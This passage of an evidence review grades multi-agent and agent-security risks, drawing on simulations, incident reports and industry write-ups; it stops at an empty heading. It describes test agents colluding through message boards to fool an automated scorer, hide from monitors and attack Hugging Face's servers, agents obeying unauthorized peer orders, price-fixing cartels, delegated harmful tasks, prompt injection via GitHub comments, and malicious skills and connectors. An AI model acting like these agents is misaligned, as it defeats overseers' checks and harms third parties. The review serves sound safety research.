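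The multi-agent risks in the surveys mostly involve agents with different owners, and there is much less evidence about such agents. The most publicized place for them to interact was Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It soon claimed about 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind them. The site also had no way to distinguish agents from people posting through scripts, so its posts are weak evidence of how agents behave with each other.

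Agents with different owners can already use some everyday services together. For example, several people's agents can add items to one DoorDash group order. But almost everything researchers know about agents that buy, sell or negotiate with one another comes from simulations.

Anthropic based one simulation on behavior it says it had seen in real deployment, though it gives no details. It asked three copies of the same model to convert a program into another language, but assigned each copy a different language and did not mention the others. The agents assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, killed each other's processes and disguised their own code. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Conflict between agents with incompatible tasks therefore gets grade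 2 (seen in deployment), based only on Anthropic's statement.

### Sharing with strangers' agents

Paliskara and colleagues ran the most thorough test of agents that serve different users. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where people had to share something. In each, they compared a single coordinator agent that served everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could communicate.

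| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for releasing code changes | Value of released changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed shared food orders or booked trips. The coordinator honored one user's particular request about twice as often as teams did.

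These results support the claim that good agents can make a bad group, but mostly not for the reason the surveys gave. The failures were not selfish behavior of the kind in the payoff table. In the computing scenarios, agents in large teams often did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but the runs where this happened usually scored higher. In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before reading the message.

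Some of the failures were easy to fix. Firmer booking instructions raised Opus 5's clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator. When the researchers reran failed group orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 orders succeeded, compared with 45.5% in a plain rerun. But these fixes require someone who can instruct every agent or change the platform, and there may be no such person when the agents belong to strangers. The comparison also favors the coordinator, which sees requests that users might not want to share. Losses of this kind between different users' agents are at grade 3 (demonstrated only).

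### Teams that check less

A team of agents with one owner avoids the conflict of interest, but it can still behave less ethically than a single agent. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that across 12 consulting and software tasks, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethical ones.

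To find out why, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave agents two goals that they could not both meet. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least

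(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending. A single agent did the whole job in some runs. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

Teams built on Claude Mythos Preview detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than about 5 for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's result in one task is therefore a poor guide to how its teams will do in another.

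Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. An agent responsible for one module often never ran the complete program. If it did notice that patients would die, it was more likely to treat the problem as someone else's.

To measure the effect, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run tested the whole program, noticed harm, and tried to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher on safety than teams. When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviors, the difference shrank to 3.9 points. On this measure, the behaviors account for

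(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

of the gap. That is good evidence that teams checked less, but the exact percentage deserves caution. The model that recorded the behaviors knew how each run had ended, which could have colored its judgment. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five were Claude models.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably work, including a group chat and having agents review each other's code, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system needed to be safe, and one agent was responsible for meeting those requirements and could change anyone's work.

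Information can also get lost between agents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts that favored the better option were divided among the agents. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent given all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases.

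An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), sorted the failures of agent teams into three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between the agents, and poor checking of results. The last group is closest to what happened in the sepsis task. But the study examined teams that fail to do their job, while the sepsis teams delivered a working program that missed patients.

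None of the five surveys listed the risk of diffusion of responsibility, which is at grade 3 so far. The title of Anwar and colleagues' chapter, "Multi-Agent Safety Is Not Assured by Single-Agent Safety", describes the sepsis result well, but the chapter's argument is based on agents with competing interests, and the agents in the sepsis case had a common goal.

### Delegating a harmful request

Responsibility can also become unclear when the user is malicious. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks. Each model first received the tasks directly. Then one copy of the model acted as a manager, which received the tasks and could pass work to a second copy that saw only the manager's instructions.

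The share of harmful tasks carried out in full rose from 31% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2, from 14% to 63% with Qwen3-Max, and from 22% to 37% with GPT-5. GPT-5 managers passed on an openly harmful instruction in only one of the 49 tasks, but their subordinates still completed 18. The managers had usually removed the harmful purpose from their instructions but left in some of the harmful work.

Delegation made two models safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20% to 4%, and Kimi K2.5's from 24% to 20%, because their managers refused more than half of the tasks outright. Ying and colleagues attribute the increases in the other models to the structure of the team. But some of the increase may come from the managers' instructions, which put them under pressure to perform, for example with a deadline. The single agents had no such pressure. The result is at grade 3, and it concerns misuse rather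 than agents misbehaving on their own.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The strongest evidence about groups of agents comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to isolate each one. Some agents had impossible tasks, and many of those agents looked for a way to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages.

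Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

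The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercises' automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform the check that the agents were trying to get past.

### Collusion

Anwar and colleagues count cooperation between agents as collusion when it undermines useful competition or harms outsiders. The agents in July cooperated secretly, and their cooperation violated OpenAI's restrictions and harmed Hugging Face. Collusion is therefore a realized harm (grade 1), even though the agents were being tested.

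OpenAI's agents had done something similar earlier in the year. For about two months, they used a nearly dormant programming wiki as a message board to share tips for cheating and hiding from human monitors (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. When the moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted directions to a backup page. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Researchers later found that the agents had reached at least 12 more sites (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

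Models from another company have also coordinated without permission. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that in the UK AISI's test of Mythos 5, copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate between runs that were supposed to be separate.

OpenAI believes the habit came from training that allowed agents to work together. It found that unauthorized communication became more frequent during one training run. Anwar and colleagues had worried that models would have too little experience of other agents, but if OpenAI is right, experience of cooperating also brings risk.

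Outsiders can check little of this. The three investigators had a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could redact non-public information, as it could in METR's earlier assessment.

The surveys' more specific concern was that agents would hide messages in innocent-looking text. In July the agents put messages in folder names, where anyone who looked could read them. The risk of hidden messages remains at grade 3.

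Price-fixing is also at grade 3. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Human sellers also match public prices, so the private agreement is the clearer case of collusion. Anderson also describes a simulated contest between vending businesses in which Claude lied and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this behavior to particular kinds of training, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out.

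### Abilities that only a group has

A thousand agents will get more done than one agent just by doing more work, so large numbers of agents are not enough to show what Anwar and colleagues called emergent functionality.

An Anthropic experiment shows how hard it is to establish the difference between agents working as a team and agents working separately. A team of 45 agents built on Mythos Preview found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately found 21. But the team processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the code that both searched, they found a similar number of flaws per amount of text processed. The flaws they found were largely different, though, with only 12 in common.

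In the Hugging Face incident, the agents specialized. Some looked for passwords, others looked for weaknesses, and one gave out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones, including administrator access to OpenAI's package server, that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

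On that judgment, emergent ability gets grade 1, because OpenAI is also a real party and had to repair its systems. Nobody has tested whether a single agent with the same total computing time would have failed. If one could have succeeded, the grade would fall to 3.

### Correlated failure

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, including the same mistakes. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their version of the code the same name.

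Such agreement can lead to worse outcomes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

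Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, so unlike in a social dilemma, each agent's choice was bad even for itself. They all appear to have reacted to the warning in the same way. Two other model families shifted in the same direction, but less completely.

Anwar and colleagues asked whether giving each agent a different personality would be enough to prevent correlated failures. A much smaller difference between agents can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using OpenAI's Sol model completed 6 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number, so the improvement came from the difference between agents. Different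 numbers did not help Claude Haiku agents, which all made the same choice whatever numbers they saw.

In April 2026, one prompt injection was reported to have worked on coding agents from three vendors: Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The reports were based on *Comment and Control*, in which the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues showed that text planted in GitHub comments and titles could take over the agents. This was a demonstration, not a real attack. It took a different form on each product, so it revealed a design that the vendors shared (an agent that reads strangers' text while holding secret keys) more than a flaw in a shared model.

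The Hugging Face incident may be a real case of correlated failure. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Anderson takes this as a sign that when one copy of a model goes wrong, others are likely to go wrong too. But some agents cited their peers' behavior as a reason for joining, so they may have been following each other instead of failing independently in the same way. An agent was also unlikely to find the board unless it was already trying to cheat. Correlated failure stays at grade 3 because these causes can't be separated using the available record.

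### Prompts that spread

A self-spreading prompt tells the agent that reads it to do something harmful and to copy the prompt into messages that other agents will read. Deng and colleagues cited the test worm Morris II, which uses such a prompt. Anderson points to more recent experiments, one of which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is easy to prevent for now. There seems to be no public record of a self-spreading prompt moving among deployed agents, so this risk is also at grade 3.

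Instructions passed from agent to agent in the Hugging Face incident. Agents that accepted assignments from the main coordinator often passed parts of them to other agents. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. In another case, an agent paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and continued. Instructions could spread this way without self-copying messages because agents accepted orders from peers that had no authority to give them.

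But some agents read the board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left. OpenAI is now building training environments to teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. This training will be hard to combine with the best remedy for diffusion of responsibility, which is to make one agent the safety lead, with authority over the others' work. The other agents need a reliable way to tell the safety lead from an agent that only claims to be in charge.

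## Malicious add-ons, and agents run by attackers

An attacker who posts instructions on a message board still has to get other agents to follow them. Attackers can avoid this by supplying part of the agent, such as a skill, a connector or an update, or by using the agent themselves.

The surveys covered the risk from tool suppliers only briefly. Deng and colleagues went furthest, with a section on "supply chain threats" from vulnerable or compromised tools. They recommended stricter audits and letting agents call only trusted tools, and noted that researchers rarely discussed the subject. But two of their main examples, a doctored web page and altered YouTube transcripts, are prompt injection. Another is Webpilot, which they describe as a malicious ChatGPT plug-in that could take over a chat and send out its history. He and colleagues mentioned agents that pass private data to an untrusted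 tool. Anwar and colleagues treated tools only as a way to extend what an agent can do.

### How an add-on gets its access

A skill is usually a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent's software shows the model a short description of each installed skill. When a task matches one, the model reads the full instructions, follows them, and runs any scripts with the agent's permissions.

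A connector is a program that operates an outside service for the agent. The user installs it, often from a public registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript packages, and gives it a key to the service. The connector then sends the model a list of its tools, and when the agent calls one, such as the tool for sending email, the connector carries out the action. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the security firm Snyk as saying that connectors typically run with high trust and broad permissions.

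Skills are dangerous mainly because they have the same permissions as the agent. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can act through the accounts the agent is already logged in to, without exploiting any software flaw. A skill for summarizing videos may therefore be able to access the user's mailbox.

Training against prompt injection does not solve this, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes how attackers exploit this by presenting theft as part of the skill's task. For example, a skill can describe reading the user's passwords as a step in setting up authentication.

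### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the main public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In early 2026 the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills on it and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools or video utilities, and 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

Most of the skills used their documentation to get the reader to install malware, presented as a prerequisite, rather than attacking the agent directly. The Mac version of the malware stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and criminals could rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. A few other skills were more subtle. Two contained a working market search with one hidden line that gave the attacker control of the computer, and a supposed weather tool sent out the file containing the agent's credentials.

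*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers needed only one instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. By February 5, another group of analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones.

Estimates of how common such skills are vary enormously. The last row of the table comes from *MalSkills* (2026), which tested a new detector on skills from seven registries.

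| Source | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, by February 16 | over 10,700 | 824 | under 7.7% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | about 0.3% |

Koi examined one marketplace in the middle of a campaign, whereas *MalSkills* covered a much larger collection and counted only skills that its detector flagged and its reviewers confirmed. The share of malicious skills on ClawHub in February 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the risk of installing a skill from elsewhere. The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. Kumar and colleagues count a campaign as one record in their registry, however many packages it contains.

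Screening by the registries offers limited protection. Of the 400 malicious skills, 262 were in three registries that claimed to run security checks. The new detector flagged 620 skills, so if the registries had blocked all of them, they would also have blocked 220 that reviewers did not confirm as malicious.

*MalSkillBench* examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar attacks on software packages, adapted to skills. A few depended on the agent. One skill, after a single use, made every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used it again. Two others rewrote the agent's prompt to give the agent a new identity and new goals.

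Koi's account documents no victims, so malicious skills get grade 2 (seen in deployment). This grade may well be too low, because someone whose passwords were stolen would have little reason to suspect a video summarizer.

### A connector that copied emails

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025 a connector on npm called postmark-mcp turned out to be an imitation. According to Koi, the connector's publisher had copied Postmark's code from a public repository. The connector worked properly for 15 versions, and developers recommended it to one another. The next version contained one extra line of code, which sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to the attacker's server.

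The attacker could succeed without deceiving the model, even if the agent wrote the right email, chose the right tool and sent the message to the right person. An approval prompt would have shown an ordinary email, and a security review of any of the first 15 versions would have found nothing wrong. Snyk noted that such messages can include password resets and invoices.

Postmark said the package was stealing users' emails and advised anyone who had used it to consider changing any credentials those emails might have contained. Malicious connectors are therefore a realized harm (grade 1), although Postmark did not identify any victims in its statement.

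### How Cline lost control of its release

The compromise of the coding agent Cline probably began with prompt injection, but it reached users through a tampered update. A series of ordinary security mistakes linked the two.

Khan reported the flaw in Cline's sorting agent on January 1, 2026 and followed up three times without a substantive answer. Khan published the details on February 9. Cline removed the agent the same day and set out to replace the credentials the flaw had exposed. On February 10 an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

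Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Its *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the company had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens. On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0.

GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records one change to the release, an added instruction to install OpenClaw. The change affected only Cline's command-line program, not the extensions that most people know as Cline. According to Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026), the security firm StepSecurity flagged the release within 14 minutes because someone had published it by hand, without the usual signed record of where it was built. The release still stayed available for almost eight hours.

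The package used in the attack was downloaded 4,000 times. Some reports said the attack reached 4,000 computers, but the actual number is unknown because one automated build system can download the same package many times. Microsoft saw only a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News.

Accounts also differ on how dangerous the unwanted program was. Likhith calls OpenClaw an exceptionally valuable implant because it can run commands, read credentials and keep running in the background, and because earlier versions had a critical flaw. The GitHub advisory rates the severity as low. The low rating fits this attack better, since the added instruction fetched the latest version of OpenClaw, which no longer had that flaw, and there is no sign that the attacker used the installed copies.

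The incident is a realized harm (grade 1) for malicious updates. The evidence is stronger than for prompt injection, because Cline confirms that someone used the token to publish the unauthorized version.

An agent can also introduce a malicious package by itself. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) describes a code change, written partly by Claude Opus, that added a malicious npm package to a cryptocurrency trading agent. The package gave hackers access to users' wallets. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details, but the route is plausible because a coding agent that picks packages makes a decision that a developer might otherwise have checked.

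### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the company blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Binance traced the campaign to June, when an engineer who wanted a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. The security team noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned much about the engineer and the rest of the development team.

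Binance listed the attackers' techniques as fake recruitment interviews, malicious downloads, the takeover of employees' devices, "compromised internal AI tooling" and an advanced method of authorizing transactions. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, also mentions a tampered developer tool. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the theft did not result from a single mistake or breach.

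The security executive Ori Segal put more emphasis on the AI tool in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argued that the tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out every other step without AI.

Segal and Binance can both be right, because a step can be new without being decisive. The grade depends on whether the hackers could have stolen the money without the tool. They had already taken over employees' devices, which might have given them the same access more slowly, and the theft also depended on getting transactions authorized. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, which suggests that ordinary access was at least part of the problem.

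The loss was real, but the $6.3 billion should not be attributed to a hijacked AI tool. The case shows that attackers who get inside a company now have a reason to look for its AI tools, which may have wide access and the trust of colleagues. The June download is closer to the other cases in that it exploited an engineer's wish to install an AI tool, but the malware did not need an agent to work.

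Neither alignment survey covered malicious add-ons, so these surveys underrated the risk most. Deng and colleagues identified it and were right that it was under-studied. In 2026, Chu still described supply-chain attacks as severely under-studied, although seven peer-reviewed papers had appeared by then on the security of MCP, the standard behind many connectors.

### When the attacker is the user

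In the security surveys, malicious users mostly attack the agent itself. But when a criminal runs an agent against somebody else's network, the agent is doing what its user wants, and the victim is a third party who may not know the agent exists.

Deng and colleagues mentioned users who direct agents to run unsafe code, and He and colleagues discussed crime chatbots such as WormGPT, but neither survey examined how agents could carry out cyberattacks. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier surveys and marked these two and Gan and colleagues' survey as not covering the use of agents for attack or defense. Anwar and colleagues discussed cyberattacks in a chapter on misuse, separately from the challenges they described for agents.

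The standard test for this risk is AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in October 2024. It gives agents 110 openly malicious tasks, in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and simulated tools for carrying them out. Agents score well by refusing. The benchmark also checks whether a jailbroken agent can still complete the tasks, because some tricks that stop a model from refusing also leave it too incoherent to be useful to a criminal. AgentHarm found that several leading models complied with many of the requests even without a jailbreak.

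AgentHarm's main limitation is that the purpose of each task is usually clear from the task itself. A careful attacker would hide the purpose or split the work into pieces that each look harmless. Ying and colleagues' experiments with manager agents showed how much harmful work models can be made to do when it is split up this way.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which Claude Code did most of the hacking. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

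According to Anthropic, human operators chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code that gave it common security tools. They told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and split the operation into small tasks that seemed innocent out of context. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by value. The operators stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from examining systems to breaking into them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

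Claude sometimes reported finding credentials that did not work, or presented public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security specialists were unconvinced. Their most practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers and confirm the story. Others pointed out that the tools were ordinary, that few of the attacks had succeeded, and that hackers had automated parts of their work for years. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica why models would comply so readily with these attackers' requests when everyone else had to put up with refusals and errors. China denied involvement. Anthropic had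 a commercial interest in the story, because it made Claude look highly capable and gave defenders a reason to use AI too.

These objections are strongest against the figure of 80% to 90%. Anthropic did not explain how it measured the share of work, and a count of individual actions would make almost any automated attack look autonomous. If a person makes the few decisions that matter and the agent runs thousands of routine commands, the percentage shows little about who was in charge. The objections are weaker against the claim that a campaign took place. Anthropic could see the attackers' requests because they were using its service, and reporting the campaign meant admitting that its safeguards had failed. The report at least partly answers Tentler's question, since it says the attackers disguised the purpose of the work. Chu cites the campaign as real-world confirmation that attackers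 exploit agents, but the source is Anthropic's report, so the citation adds no independent evidence.

### Evidence from 2026

In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers provided better evidence, which did not depend on an AI company's own logs. They described a Russian-speaking individual or small group that had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. The attacker had left working files on an open server, including AI-generated attack plans and the victims' settings.

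The attacker used basic methods, getting in through weak passwords on exposed devices, and tended to give up on well-defended targets. Amazon's researchers judged that the attacker had limited skills but that AI had let them work on a scale that would once have required a larger team. The case is much better evidence of harm than of autonomy, because a person was still directing the attacks that the AI planned and wrote software for.

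In the same month, Bloomberg reported a finding by the security firm Gambit that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a breach, so this case is less certain.

The accidents in AI companies' own tests are more direct evidence that agents can carry out real intrusions with little or no human guidance. No human attacker was directing OpenAI's agents when they got into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, or Claude Mythos 5 when it entered a security company's database. A criminal might not be able to get a public product to do the same, because companies add safeguards to the models they sell. But those safeguards don't help when the attacker runs an openly available model on private hardware.

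The firewall intrusions show that attackers' use of agents is a realized harm (grade 1). The claim that an agent has run most of a criminal or state campaign by itself is less well supported, because it rests mainly on Anthropic's account.

The risk from agents run by attackers was more underrated than the risk from malicious add-ons, chiefly by the three security surveys. All three discussed malicious add-ons to some extent, but none systematically examined how agents could be used to attack others. This is partly because their purpose was to review threats to agents. Chu draws a similar boundary in 2026, leaving out most misuse by humans on the grounds that a separate literature covers it. This division is reasonable, but someone who read only the security surveys would have learned much less about how criminals could use agents than about how to protect agents from criminals.

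## What incident collections contain that the surveys do not

A search limited to incidents that fit a listed risk will miss harms that nobody listed. In 2026 two groups of researchers instead gathered incidents first and classified them afterward, so their collections can be used to identify recorded failures that the surveys left out.

### 487 records and how they became public

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and press reports. They found 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They required each record to have a source they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. One person assigned the labels and another checked them all. The checker could see the first person's labels, so the check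 doesn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

One label shows how an event became public. The table covers all the records first, then only those in which a generative system, such as a language model, took the action itself.

| How the event became public | All records | Realized harm | Generative system acted | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
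| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

The difference in the table between accidents (87 of 92) and security flaws (2 of 199) mostly reflects why people report them, so it is not good evidence that accidents are far more dangerous. People usually report an accident because they have lost something, and they rarely report a near miss. Researchers disclose a flaw so that the vendor can fix it before anyone gets hurt.

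Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involve realized harm, but this share depends on which sources are included and does not measure an agent's chance of doing harm. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 242 of the records. One security research site, Embracethered, supplied 75 records, none with realized harm. Leaving that site out raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest publishers raises it to 40%.

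In 44 of the 92 failures with no adversary, the system was a physical machine without generative AI, and in another ten the system did not itself act. That leaves 38 records, with 34 realized harms, as the closest count for language model agents.

The registry adds little evidence that agents cause more harm when they act alone, though there are other reasons to expect it. Among the 336 records, the share with realized harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalog for this difference, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

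### 695 incidents and twelve kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began with 3,754 records from two public databases, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They searched by product name, tag and title, screened 950 candidates and kept 695, each involving a deployed system that had failed someone who used or encountered it. The collection therefore leaves out the disclosures and demonstrations that dominate the registry.

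The researchers drew their categories from the incidents themselves. They described what had gone wrong in 200 of them, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds until they had 12 "failure modes". One incident can involve several modes. They also rated the system's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions, and as high if it made and carried out decisions between the points where a person took part. They rated 453 incidents low and 242 high, and all 12 modes occurred at both levels.

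As a check, they examined 280 random records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those it should have found. None of the 23 needed a new category, which is some evidence that the list of modes is fairly complete for these databases.

The collection defines "agent" much more broadly than a language model that calls tools. It includes companion chatbots, Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Tesla's Autopilot. The high-autonomy incidents better reflect the agents the surveys discussed, though they also include Autopilot.

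### The twelve modes beside the surveys' headings

In the next table, "yes" means at least one survey describes the same mechanism, even if not in a chapter on agents. "In part" means a survey covers only one form of the failure, or only a condition that makes it possible.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Closest entry in the surveys | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | Attributing AI output | in part |
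| Unclear provenance of information | 184 | 40 | Hallucination, attributing AI output | in part |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | Internal steps that are hard to observe | yes |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Plans that break the user's constraints | in part |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | Underspecified goals, excess permissions | yes |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | Overreliance, planning errors that grow | yes |
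| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | Directness of impact | in part |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | Resistance to shutdown, a different mechanism | no |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Irreversible harm, in passing | no |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | 43 | 13 | Lifelong learning | yes |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | Excess permissions | in part |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | Overreliance, emotional attachment | yes |

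Several of the surveys warned about the most common high-autonomy failure, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked. This happened in 91 of the 242 incidents.

In their survey, Deng and colleagues list "planning threats", which include plans that break constraints the user has set, with no attacker involved. This entry fits the Replit deletion better than underspecified goals do, although it is still unknown why the agent ignored the freeze. It doesn't cover the rest of "insufficient control", such as a product that users can't pause.

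The match on dependency is weaker. Anwar and colleagues warned that people might rely on language models too much and lose skills by handing work to them, and Deng and colleagues warned of emotional attachment. But 49 of the 54 recorded cases involved systems with low autonomy, many of them companion chatbots, so the cases confirm a warning about chatbots more than one about agents.

The two autonomy levels differ most in how often there was no time to intervene, which was the case in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others. Chan and colleagues' "directness of impact" describes the underlying condition, an action with no human in between. Speed gets little attention in any of the surveys, but it mattered in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

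### Who is speaking, and for whom

A person dealing with an agent may not know that it is an agent or what authority it has. Anwar and colleagues discussed how hard it is to recognize AI output and trace it to a system or user, but they treated this as an obstacle to preventing malicious use.

People can misjudge an agent's authority even when no one acts maliciously. Wang and colleagues cite a support agent at Cursor that answered customers under the name "Sam" and attributed a login bug to a company policy that did not exist. Customers took this as an official statement, and some reportedly canceled their subscriptions. A watermark, one of the remedies the survey considered, might have revealed that a machine wrote the message, but it would not have shown whether the machine was authorized to speak for the company.

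### Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

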